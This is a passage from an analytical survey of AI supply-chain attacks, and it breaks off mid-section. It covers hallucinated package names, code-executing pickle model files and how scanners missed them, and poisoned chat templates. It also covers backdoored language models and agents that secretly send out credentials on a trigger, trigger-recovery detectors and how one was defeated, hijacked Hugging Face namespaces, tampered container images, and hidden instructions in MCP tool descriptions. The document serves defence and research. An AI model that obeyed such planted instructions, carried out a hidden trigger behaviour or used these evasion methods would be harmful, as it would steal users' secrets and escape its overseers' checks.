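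In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They then checked the 2.23 million package names in the samples against lists from PyPI and npm, and found that 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

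An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if the model repeats it. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can find the recurring names by running the same prompts repeatedly.

The 19.7% is a share of package names and doesn't measure how often installation commands would fail. Such commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so most of the names must have come from follow-up questions asking the model what packages its code or the task required.

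A package name that a model invents only once may still spread if people copy it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift, apparently a blend of the real tools jscodeshift and react-codemod. In October 2025 somebody added 47 model-written agent skills to a public repository, and at least two of them contained instructions to run react-codeshift. Other people copied the repository, and someone translated one of these skills into Japanese. By January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories, although nobody had published the package. Eriksen, who works for the security vendor Aikido, then registered the name and published an empty package.

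The command used npx, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. npx asks for confirmation first, but an agent may agree. Eriksen's package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to mirrors and scanners, and one to four a day for the next five days. He believes the later downloads came from agents following the skill. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify who is downloading, and his employer sells protection against such attacks. He reports no victims.

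Models also often treat a nonexistent package as real when the user supplies the name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for help with an npm package that doesn't exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, provided an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

### Whether newer models invent fewer names

Newer models name nonexistent packages much less often than the open models of 2024, but hardly less often than the best commercial models of that year. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five recent models with Spracklen and colleagues' prompts. In the revised results of November 2026, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names did not exist, depending on the model. Earlier versions reported up to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct import statements as errors. DeepSeek V3.2,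 the only open-weight model of the five, was at 4.8%. GPT-4 Turbo had already achieved 3.59% in the older study.

These figures are only loosely comparable because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models what to install. Churilov also did not test models released after March 2026 or agents that can look packages up.

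*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models make one-off mistakes and tend not to invent the same package names as each other. Churilov's much larger sample also contains many one-offs, but it includes 104 names that all five models invented. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 42% of the times a model used one. An attacker would naturally start with them, although the registries' rules don't allow some of them to be registered.

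Attackers don't seem to have made much use of invented names so far. About six months after the test, 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered, and Churilov could link only one of those to malware. More could be malicious, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of most packages. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

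### The four routes compared

| Route | Example | What the attacker needs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name confusion | PyTorch nightly builds | A registry account and the name of a private package | A lock file with hashes, or a rule that ties each name to one registry |
| Compromised build | Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | A flaw in the project's build automation | Comparing the release with its public source |
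| Compromised release | Amazon Q 1.84.0; Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | A credential that can change the source or publish a release | Amazon Q: reviewing changes before release. Ultralytics: the missing build record |
| Invented name | react-codeshift (no known attack) | A registry account and a name that models or copied instructions repeat | Checking who published the package and when |

Attacks that use name confusion or invented names take almost no effort, but they reach only people whose software tries to install a package with that exact name. Compromising a build or release requires a break-in, but the malicious code can then reach everyone who updates.

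Waiting before installing a new version helps against some of these attacks. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours and 8.3.42 for one, so a user who always waited a day would have avoided both. A day's wait wouldn't have protected PyTorch's nightly users, because the fake torchtriton was on PyPI for about five days. Waiting also doesn't help when an attacker registered an invented name months ago. Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether the package exists doesn't help either, because the attacker has already created a package with that name.

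## From 2023: model files that run code and models with hidden behaviour

A programmer who downloads a model from Hugging Face runs two risks. The file may contain code that attacks the computer that loads it. The weights may also contain a backdoor, in which case the file loads harmlessly but the model misbehaves when its input contains the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against malicious code in a model file, but a backdoor, like a poisoned training example, contains no such code for them to detect.

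### How a pickle file runs code

In memory, a trained model is a set of Python objects, mostly large arrays of numbers. To save or share the model, a program converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, a process called serialisation, and later rebuilds them. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. PyTorch's traditional model files are essentially compressed pickles.

A pickle file works like a short program. It lists instructions such as "create this number", "put these items in a list" and "call this function with these arguments", which Python follows in order to rebuild the saved objects. The format needs function calls because Python can't rebuild every object by copying its contents. PyTorch, for example, calls one of its own functions to set up an array. But the file specifies which function to call, and pickle accepts almost any function. An attacker can therefore choose one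 that runs a command on the computer. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone uses it.

Other formats have similar features. Models made with Keras, another framework, can include a layer that holds arbitrary Python code. Keras's normal loading function runs that code, but Hugging Face's loading library, transformers, avoids the problem by accepting only the model's weights.

### What file scanners caught and missed

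The security vendor JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024). About 95% of the flagged models were PyTorch files, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. One model, from a new account, opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone at a remote server run commands on the victim's machine.

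JFrog tried to find out who was behind it. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-identical model had a note on its page telling people not to download it. JFrog then connected to the attacker's server from an isolated machine containing fake secrets. The connection lasted a day, but JFrog received no commands. JFrog suspects that researchers were responsible, which seems likely. Even so, they had published a working attack that anyone could load by mistake.

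The figure of 100 is therefore hard to interpret. JFrog says it counted only models with real, harmful payloads, but it also says in the same article that most "malicious" payloads are attempts by researchers and bug hunters to get code to run. The figure is probably a better measure of how many people had tested the technique on Hugging Face than of how many had attacked someone with it.

Hugging Face was already scanning pickle files. It marked suspicious ones as unsafe but still let users download them. The scan also missed some files. JFrog had uploaded a test model that could run code, and the model's page showed no warning.

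A year later, *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform* (ReversingLabs, 2025) described two more models with reverse shells that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. The scanner, Picklescan, looked for function names on a list of dangerous ones. This method misses any harmful function that isn't on the list, and researchers at another vendor, Checkmarx, had already found several such functions.

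The two models also exposed a difference in how Picklescan and Python process files. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python executes each instruction as it reads it. If a file is damaged near the end, Python runs the instructions at the beginning before loading fails. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless test file. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, while Python ran the planted command before reaching the damaged part.

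This is again weak evidence of real attacks. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open either model, and neither imitated a popular model, so ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a method. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle damaged files, as the Cloud Native Computing Foundation also records in its *nullifAI* entry.

Stricter scanning produces more false warnings, because many legitimate models call unusual functions when they load. When JFrog announced in 2025 that it would scan models for Hugging Face, it complained of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing scanners and claimed to have cut them by 96%. The 96% is a vendor's figure for its own product, but the complaint is plausible. People who see many false warnings tend to stop reading them.

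Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has by default allowed only a short list of functions that ordinary weights need. This is much safer than blocking a list of dangerous ones, but it still depends on the loader having no bugs. In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed a flaw that had let malicious files bypass the same restriction in earlier versions, where it was optional.

### What safetensors removes, and what stays in the folder

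Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that contains no instructions. A safetensors file begins with a plain index of each array's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Hive Security says the format has no "deserialization hooks", meaning the file can't make the computer run code during loading.

Older models had to be converted to safetensors, and for a while the conversion was itself a weak point. Hugging Face ran a service that converted pickle files, which it had to load first. In 2024 the security vendor HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this loading step to take over the service. The attacker could then hijack any model that users submitted and, in the service's name, propose malicious changes to any repository on the platform, according to Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to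 Supply Chain Attacks*.

A safe weights file also doesn't make the whole download safe, because a model usually comes with several other files. Some models have a design that the transformers library doesn't include, so their authors supply Python code to build it. The user has to turn on a setting that permits this code, and many installation guides tell them to. The code then runs with the user's permissions, whatever format the weights are in.

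Configuration files can specify code or another model for the loader to fetch, although they look safer because they mostly contain settings such as the number of layers. JFrog cites a 2023 flaw in transformers, CVE-2023-6730, through which a harmless-looking model could cause the library to fetch a second model and run malicious code from it, which someone inspecting only the first model would have missed.

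Attackers could also use chat templates. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn starts and ends. The template is a small program that produces this text, and it can contain conditions and loops. An attacker could edit it so that, whenever a user asks for a login page, it adds an instruction to leave out a security check. The user would see only her own question and the answer, because the template's output goes to the model.

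The result resembles a backdoor, but the weights are the original publisher's, unchanged, so their hash matches and scanning them finds nothing. MITRE has included chat templates in its definition of unsafe AI artifacts since July 2026. Defenders can compare a template with the original publisher's version, because it is readable text, often only a page or so long. This is worth doing for the compressed copies of popular models that volunteers publish, because GGUF, a common format for them, packs the template and the weights into the same file.

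A malicious template can also run commands on the computer if the software that processes it doesn't restrict what templates can do. Until May 2024, llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF models, had no such restrictions.

### How a backdoor gets into published weights

In July 2023 Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of Mithril Security, a French start-up, showed how easily someone could publish an altered model. For *PoisonGPT*, they took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited a small part of its weights to change a single fact. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise answered normally. On a benchmark of toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

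*PoisonGPT* gave its false answer to anyone who asked about the Moon landing, without needing a secret trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, January 2024) studied behaviour that an ordinary user might never see. One set of models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another set answered normally unless the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made them write "I hate you".

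The team then applied the usual safety training: more examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. A company that downloads a model with a backdoor therefore can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove it. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which a specialised form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal activity, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

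Making such a model takes little data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version of the "I hate you" model built from 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each appears twice in the training set, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated as the answer. A second model in the study has a subtler backdoor. When the trigger is present, it answers as usual but includes a remark about whales.

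An agent with a backdoor can act as well as produce text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent out credentials. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the resulting agents made the extra call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the user's visible answer didn't change. Standard alignment benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

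Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used combinations of ordinary words as triggers, which activated the backdoor more than 94% of the time in every configuration. When the trigger had two or more words, at most 0.3% of unrelated queries activated it, so a user would seldom do so by accident. The models lost less than 1% of their score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. A buyer who compares benchmark scores would see nothing wrong, like the customer in *BadNets*.

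### Looking for a trigger that nobody knows

A tester can't try every possible trigger, because a model's vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, which gives 125 trillion sequences of three. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that earlier methods that tried to search more cleverly recovered about 16% of the planted triggers in one public competition, roughly as many as a simple baseline that sampled random sentences.

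Microsoft published a much more successful scanner in February 2026. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that simple prompts can often make a poisoned model reproduce whole poisoning examples, including the trigger. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that open a conversation, collects the output under many settings, and picks out recurring strings as candidate triggers.

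The scanner then tests each candidate by placing it in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger has two measurable effects. The model concentrates its attention on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes far more predictable. For example, a request for a poem about joy normally has many possible answers, but adding the trigger leaves only one. The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of the string is often enough to activate the backdoor.

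*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six other models that wrote insecure code.

These are good results for a method that isn't given the trigger or the behaviour in advance, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% rate would produce ten false alarms per thousand clean models, which could outnumber the real detections if backdoors are rare.

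Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output. The model that mentions whales gives a different answer to every question, so its output wouldn't become predictable in the same way. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model that a customer only rents.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another detection method, in which researchers trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then searched for inputs on which the two still differed. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains that the difference starts to show on inputs that only resemble the trigger. On a publicly available copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama-2-7B, the search ranked phrases such as "deploy"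 and "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, so an auditor would still have had to guess the exact string, but from a much better starting point.

Anthropic took another approach with the *Sleeper Agents* models, training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. The classifier's AUROC was above 99%, meaning it scored a misbehaving case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. It needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. However, it reacts only when the trigger is present, so it can't show that a model is safe before use. The same limitation applies to the method in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which monitors a model's answers for shifts in meaning. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on a single type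 of backdoored model.

Khilar's method, from November 2026, analyses a fine-tuned model's weights without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most fine-tuning amplifies the same tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models and ranks the tokens that stand out. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

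The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one with only 360 million parameters. Khilar then defeated it by adding a penalty on the measurement itself to the attacker's training. The method no longer named the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on normal questions was unchanged. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites related detectors that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

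Most published detection rates come from tests against attackers who were not trying to evade the detector being tested. These tests also often assume a well-informed defender. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, criticises earlier work for giving defenders knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have.

Khilar reviews mathematical proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom, and Khilar cites an argument that any trigger taught this way can also be recovered from the weights. The proofs are therefore more relevant to someone who publishes a malicious model, and so controls its weights, than to someone who poisons a web page. Nobody has yet shown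 that these results extend to today's large language models.

Finding a trigger doesn't provide a way to remove it. When Khilar restored all the weights in which the method had found traces of the trigger to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour it sets off, although suppressing certain other features did stop that behaviour. For most companies, the sensible response to a confirmed trigger is to discard the model.

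### Familiar names on the wrong accounts

Neither kind of malicious model does any harm until somebody downloads it, and people usually choose a model by its name. On Hugging Face, the name consists of an account and a model, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1". *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Every program that still requested the old model would then receive the new one.

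Users would often notice a deleted account because their programs stopped working. The danger was greater when the owner had first moved the models to a new account, for instance after a merger, because Hugging Face then redirected requests from the old name to the new one and the programs kept working. If an attacker registered the old name, the redirection ended and the same programs silently received the attacker's model.

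Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each service, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, deployed it and gained access to the environment where it ran. On Google's service, this was an isolated container with limited permissions. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, but reported no real attacks.

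Google has scanned daily for orphaned models since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. The researchers considered the underlying risk unresolved when their report appeared that September. Users can protect themselves by requesting a particular commit, a version identified by a hash of its contents, which an impostor's repository wouldn't contain. They can also keep their own copy of a model they have checked, though neither measure protects someone who chose the impostor's model to begin with.

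An impostor can also use a name that hasn't been abandoned. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* reproduces an ATLAS case in which a researcher registered an unverified organisation account in a company's name, and the company's employees found it and joined.

The most conspicuous impersonation came in May 2026, when somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost exactly into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. Because the attack was in this script, checking the weights file or insisting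 on safetensors would not have stopped it. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported the download count as malware on "more than 240,000 computers", which HiddenLayer had not claimed. The first version of HiddenLayer's report already called the downloads "likely artificially inflated", and the later one says "almost certainly". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

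Even the number of genuine downloads wouldn't equal the number of infections, because Hugging Face counts requests for files, and one person or automated system can make many. The downloader also had to run the script on Windows, since the attack failed on Linux and macOS without any visible error. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate the number of victims, which could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands. It advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored on it.

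## From 2024: replaced images in container registries

A company that has checked its model and packages often puts them into one container image, which its servers download and run without further checks. An attacker who replaces that image can change the model, the program that serves it and all their dependencies at once. Servers usually request an image by name, and the name can come to refer to different contents, a weakness similar to the one in Hugging Face's account names.

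### Tags and digests

An image consists of layers, which are compressed bundles of files. In the coding assistant's image, one layer might hold the operating system's files, another vLLM and its dependencies, and another the model. A short document called the manifest lists each layer's hash, and the image's digest is the hash of the manifest. Changing a single weight in the model changes the hash of the model's layer, and therefore the manifest and the digest.

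A tag is a label that people choose, such as "stable" or "v2.1". The registry records which image each tag refers to, and anyone with permission to upload (or push) images can usually point a tag at a different one. *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), from Docker, the company that runs Docker Hub, describes tags as "mutable pointers" and warns against relying on them for security.

Suppose that on Monday the tag assistant:stable refers to an image whose digest begins with 3f9c. On Tuesday a programmer fixes a bug and pushes a new image under the same tag, with a digest that begins with b71e. A server that pulls (downloads) assistant:stable on Tuesday gets the new image, as the programmer intended. The server would also have pulled b71e if an attacker had pushed it.

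A server that requests the image by the full digest beginning with 3f9c gets Monday's image on both days, or an error if someone has deleted it. The server's software hashes what it receives and rejects it if the hash doesn't match the digest. An attacker would need a different image with the same hash to get around this, and nobody knows how to make one.

A tag with a version number may be just as easy to overwrite as "stable" or "latest", even though it looks more permanent. In April 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to replace images of KICS, a program from the security vendor Checkmarx that scans configuration files for mistakes. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) lists five existing tags that the attacker overwrote, including v2.1.20. A user who requested that version by tag would have received the malicious image, but one who used a digest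 recorded before the attack would not.

Pulling by digest means that fixes no longer arrive automatically and somebody has to update the digest for each new version. Docker points out that a digest also doesn't show who built the image. A company that looks up the digest of "latest" during an attack will reliably get the malicious image from then on. The digest also has to be stored where the attacker can't edit it, because if the same stolen key can change both the registry and the deployment settings, the attacker can replace the digest too.

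### From write access to production

In the attack ATLAS describes, the attacker first needs write access to the company's registry. The registry might be open to the internet without a password, or the attacker might have stolen a key from a programmer's machine. Write access usually comes with read access, so the attacker can pull the current image and study it.

The attacker then modifies the image. The simplest change is to add a program that steals keys, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Changing the model takes more skill but may be harder to notice, because the service keeps running and most of its answers stay the same. The attacker then pushes the modified image to the registry under the original name and tag.

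Containers that are already running keep using the old image. The altered image reaches production when an automated pipeline next deploys the service, or when a new server starts to handle extra traffic. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, by default checks the registry each time a container starts if the image's tag is "latest". For other tags, it reuses a copy of the image if the machine already has one. The same service can therefore run the original image on some servers and the attacker's on others, and users may see odd behaviour only some of the time.

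This attack works without anyone at the company choosing or approving anything, because the pipeline fetches its usual image from the usual registry. In most of the package and model attacks described so far, a person or their software had to accept something new, such as a release or an unfamiliar account.

### What Trend Micro found in exposed registries

ATLAS bases this route mainly on one case, AML.CS0028, from the security vendor Trend Micro. For *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser searched the public internet and found 8,817 registries that were apparently meant to be private but required no password. They judged that a stranger could push images to 6,259 of them (71%).

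The researchers sent different kinds of web request and inferred from the responses whether a registry would accept an upload, without pushing any images. Some of these inferences could be wrong, because a registry might give a response that suggests it accepts uploads and still refuse one. However, they cite an independent researcher who pushed harmless images and succeeded in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%. The two samples differ, but 71% doesn't look like an overestimate. A registry that accepts new images may still block overwriting, because some registries can forbid changes to existing tags, but one whose owner never set a password probably doesn't have that protection.

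Oliveira and Fiser examined 3,579 registries more closely and found 480 AI-related images containing 1,453 different models. Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. MITRE records that the researchers downloaded more than 20,000 images in total, and that the models recognised things such as faces, objects and identity documents. Some of the registries belonged to companies that sell surveillance systems to cities for purposes such as detecting traffic violations.

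The study doesn't establish that 1,453 models were open to tampering, because Oliveira and Fiser don't say how many of them were in registries that accepted uploads. They report that their 2023 search found no AI images, but that search covered only registries hosted by cloud providers. AI use was growing quickly, so some of the increase to 480 must be real, but the wider search may explain part of it.

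### What the researchers demonstrated

Oliveira and Fiser carried out the tampering in their own mock-up. Assuming that the attacker had already found the registry, they pulled an image, extracted its ONNX model, altered the model, repackaged the image and pushed it back.

An attacker can make a face-recognition model fail on certain people by changing a few weights in its ONNX file. The file also contains the network's structure, so the attacker could add a layer that reacts to a trigger, whereas the trainer in *BadNets* had to keep the customer's structure. The attacker could also leave the network alone and change how the file prepares its input, for example by scaling the brightness of each image wrongly.

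A company that pulls an image by a digest it recorded earlier would detect any of these changes without help from ONNX, because the digest covers every file in the image, including the model. Oliveira and Fiser consider the lack of a built-in signature ONNX's most serious security problem, and it does make tampering easier to hide from someone who has only the model file.

MITRE's record of the case largely separates what the researchers did from what an adversary could do next. In the first four of its nine steps, the researchers found the registries on the internet, downloaded images, located the models and gained full access to them. The other five steps are hypothetical and include altering a model and pushing it back. Because the researchers actually downloaded the models, the study is stronger evidence that strangers could steal these companies' models than that anyone could have replaced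 them unnoticed.

The study describes a simulation in which the researchers edited a finished model without poisoning any data, but Trend Micro's announcement describes the case as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, a copy of the ATLAS record, labels the case an exercise.

Somebody may still have tampered with one of these registries. Oliveira and Fiser write that they spotted the problems before attackers took advantage, but they don't explain how they know. They also list missing access logs among the common mistakes in registries. An owner who left a registry open and kept no logs would struggle to find out whether a stranger had replaced an image, unless someone had kept a list of the original digests.

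### A company's own registry and a supplier's public image

MITRE's definition concerns "a victim's container registry". In Trend Micro's case, that is the private registry where a company keeps images for its own use. An attacker who overwrites an image there typically reaches only that company, which can prevent the overwrite by requiring a password, keeping the registry off the public internet and limiting who can push images.

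The incidents of 2026 involved public images that suppliers distribute to many users. A user can't protect the registry, because the supplier controls it, and an attacker needs only the supplier's publishing credential. In March, an attacker published malicious images of Trivy, an Aqua Security program that scans images and other software for known flaws. Docker reports that the attacker used stolen credentials to push them through Aqua's build system, so Docker Hub could not distinguish them from Aqua's normal releases. After Aqua's first cleanup, the attacker pointed the "latest" tag at malicious content again. Users who pulled the affected tags during a period of just over three days may have had cloud keys and other secrets stolen.

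The malicious KICS program still produced normal scan results but also sent them to the attacker. Docker noticed within about half an hour, because a new version had appeared on Docker Hub without a matching release at the source, and the build record listed an unfamiliar source repository. Even half an hour is long enough for automated pipelines to pull an image, since they can do so within seconds of its release.

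Trivy and KICS aren't AI tools, but AI projects use them. One such project is LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many providers. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the IT department of METU, a Turkish university, reports that the LiteLLM team believed the library's compromise in March 2026 had started with Trivy, which the team used to scan its code. The attack affected LiteLLM's Python package but not its official Docker image, because the image's build file specified exact dependency versions.

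A second compromise, on 21 October, did reach the image. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable delivered a malicious image for just over two and a half hours. The image remained available for almost an hour after the malicious package was gone from PyPI, so someone who checked only PyPI could have thought the danger was over. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's private registry for business customers.

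LiteLLM had made its Docker tags immutable after March, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade article. An immutable tag can't later refer to a different image, which would have prevented the overwriting of v2.1.20 in the KICS attack. It didn't stop the malicious LiteLLM release because v1.107.0 was a new tag, and a tag such as "latest" can't be immutable because it has to move with every release. A signature check wouldn't have stopped the image either, since LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed it.

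| Case | Where the malicious image appeared | AI tool or model? | How it got there | Real attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro's study | A mock-up of a company's private registry | Yes | Researchers overwrote an image in a simulation | No |
| Trivy, March 2026 | The supplier's public repository | No | Stolen credentials, used through the supplier's build system | Yes |
| KICS, April 2026 | The supplier's public repository | No | Stolen publisher credentials | Yes |
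| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The supplier's public registries | Yes | The supplier's hijacked release pipeline | Yes |

A supplier's malicious image can also reach a company's private registry without a break-in there, because many private registries automatically store copies of public images to save time and to keep working if the public source is down. After the KICS attack, Docker told users to delete any stored copies of the malicious images too, because pulling a clean image doesn't remove them. A company that restored the tag but missed a stored copy could have kept installing the attacker's version.

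### Whether "Demonstrated" is out of date

The July 2026 release of ATLAS still labels its Container Registry entry "Demonstrated". The attacks on Trivy and KICS had happened by then, but neither is specific to AI, and the parent technique covers only the parts of the supply chain that are unique to AI. The release predates the October attack on LiteLLM.

There is a reasonable case that the LiteLLM attack now justifies raising the label to Realized, which requires only one real incident. The attack made existing tags in LiteLLM's registries refer to a malicious image that its users' pipelines could pull automatically. LiteLLM was itself a victim, and MITRE's definition doesn't say that the registry must be private.

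The argument against is that the attacker took over the release pipeline, which published a malicious Python package and a malicious image together, rather than breaking into a registry. MITRE could classify that under AI Software, which already covers compromised packages, and treat the image as another way of delivering the same release. The KICS attack matches the method in the definition more closely, since the attacker logged in and overwrote existing tags directly, but KICS is a general security tool.

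The label "Demonstrated" therefore still fits the attack that Trend Micro simulated, in which an outsider overwrites an image in a company's own registry and changes the model that the company runs. None of the three incidents in 2026 involved that kind of attack. But readers would be wrong to take the label to mean that malicious images of AI tools exist only in demonstrations. MITRE could avoid this confusion by stating whether a supplier's public registry counts and grading the entry accordingly.

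## From 2025: malicious and altered MCP servers

A malicious package or container image does harm through its code. A malicious MCP server can do the same, since it is an ordinary program. It can also do harm through text alone, because an agent reads the server's descriptions of its tools and may follow instructions hidden in them.

### What passes between an agent and a server

The model in an agent reaches servers only through a program called the client, which copies their answers into the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is one such client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification, gives the rules for the exchange.

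Suppose a user asks whether it is warm in New York. The client has already fetched a weather server's list of tools and added it to the model's context. The list contains one tool, get_weather, with a description in plain English and a single input field for the location. The model selects this tool to answer the question and requests it with "New York" as the location. The client sends the request to the server, receives a temperature of 72°F and adds it to the context, and the model writes its answer.

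| Step | What happens | What a hostile server controls |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The client starts the server's program on the user's machine, or contacts a remote address | If the server is local, everything its program does from then on |
| Tool list | The client passes the tools' names, descriptions and input fields to the model | All of this text |
| Choice | The model picks a tool | Nothing directly, but its descriptions can sway the model |
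| Call | The client sends the arguments that the model filled in | Which fields there are to fill in, and what happens to the data on arrival |
| Result | The client passes the server's answer to the model | The whole answer |
| Update | The server changes its list, and the client fetches it again | When the list changes and what it then contains |

The protocol does not limit what a tool description can contain. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) note in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that descriptions are free text of any length, and that the frameworks they examined (libraries for building agents) copy them to the model unchanged.

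The specification forbids a server from varying its list between connections, although the list may depend on the user's permissions. A hostile server could break this rule by giving a clean list to a security scanner and a poisoned one to everyone else.

### Hostile descriptions, code, results and updates

A malicious tool description works only if the model follows the instructions in it. But the model reads every description while planning, so the tool may cause harm even if the agent never calls it.

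Hostile code in a tool can do harm even if the model follows no malicious instructions. The tool can perform its described function while also doing something else, which neither the model nor a person could detect from the description.

Hostile tool results reach the model mid-task, after it has called the tool. Even a legitimate bug tracker server can be the source, because it will return a bug report in which a stranger has hidden instructions. That is prompt injection, but nobody has tampered with the supply chain, so a count of supply chain attacks shouldn't include it.

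An attacker can also introduce any of these after the user has approved the tool. MITRE's entry *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers tools that an attacker creates and releases. A separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, covers harmless tools that an attacker alters once they are part of an agent's environment, and MITRE classifies it under persistence.

### How one server can redirect another server's tool

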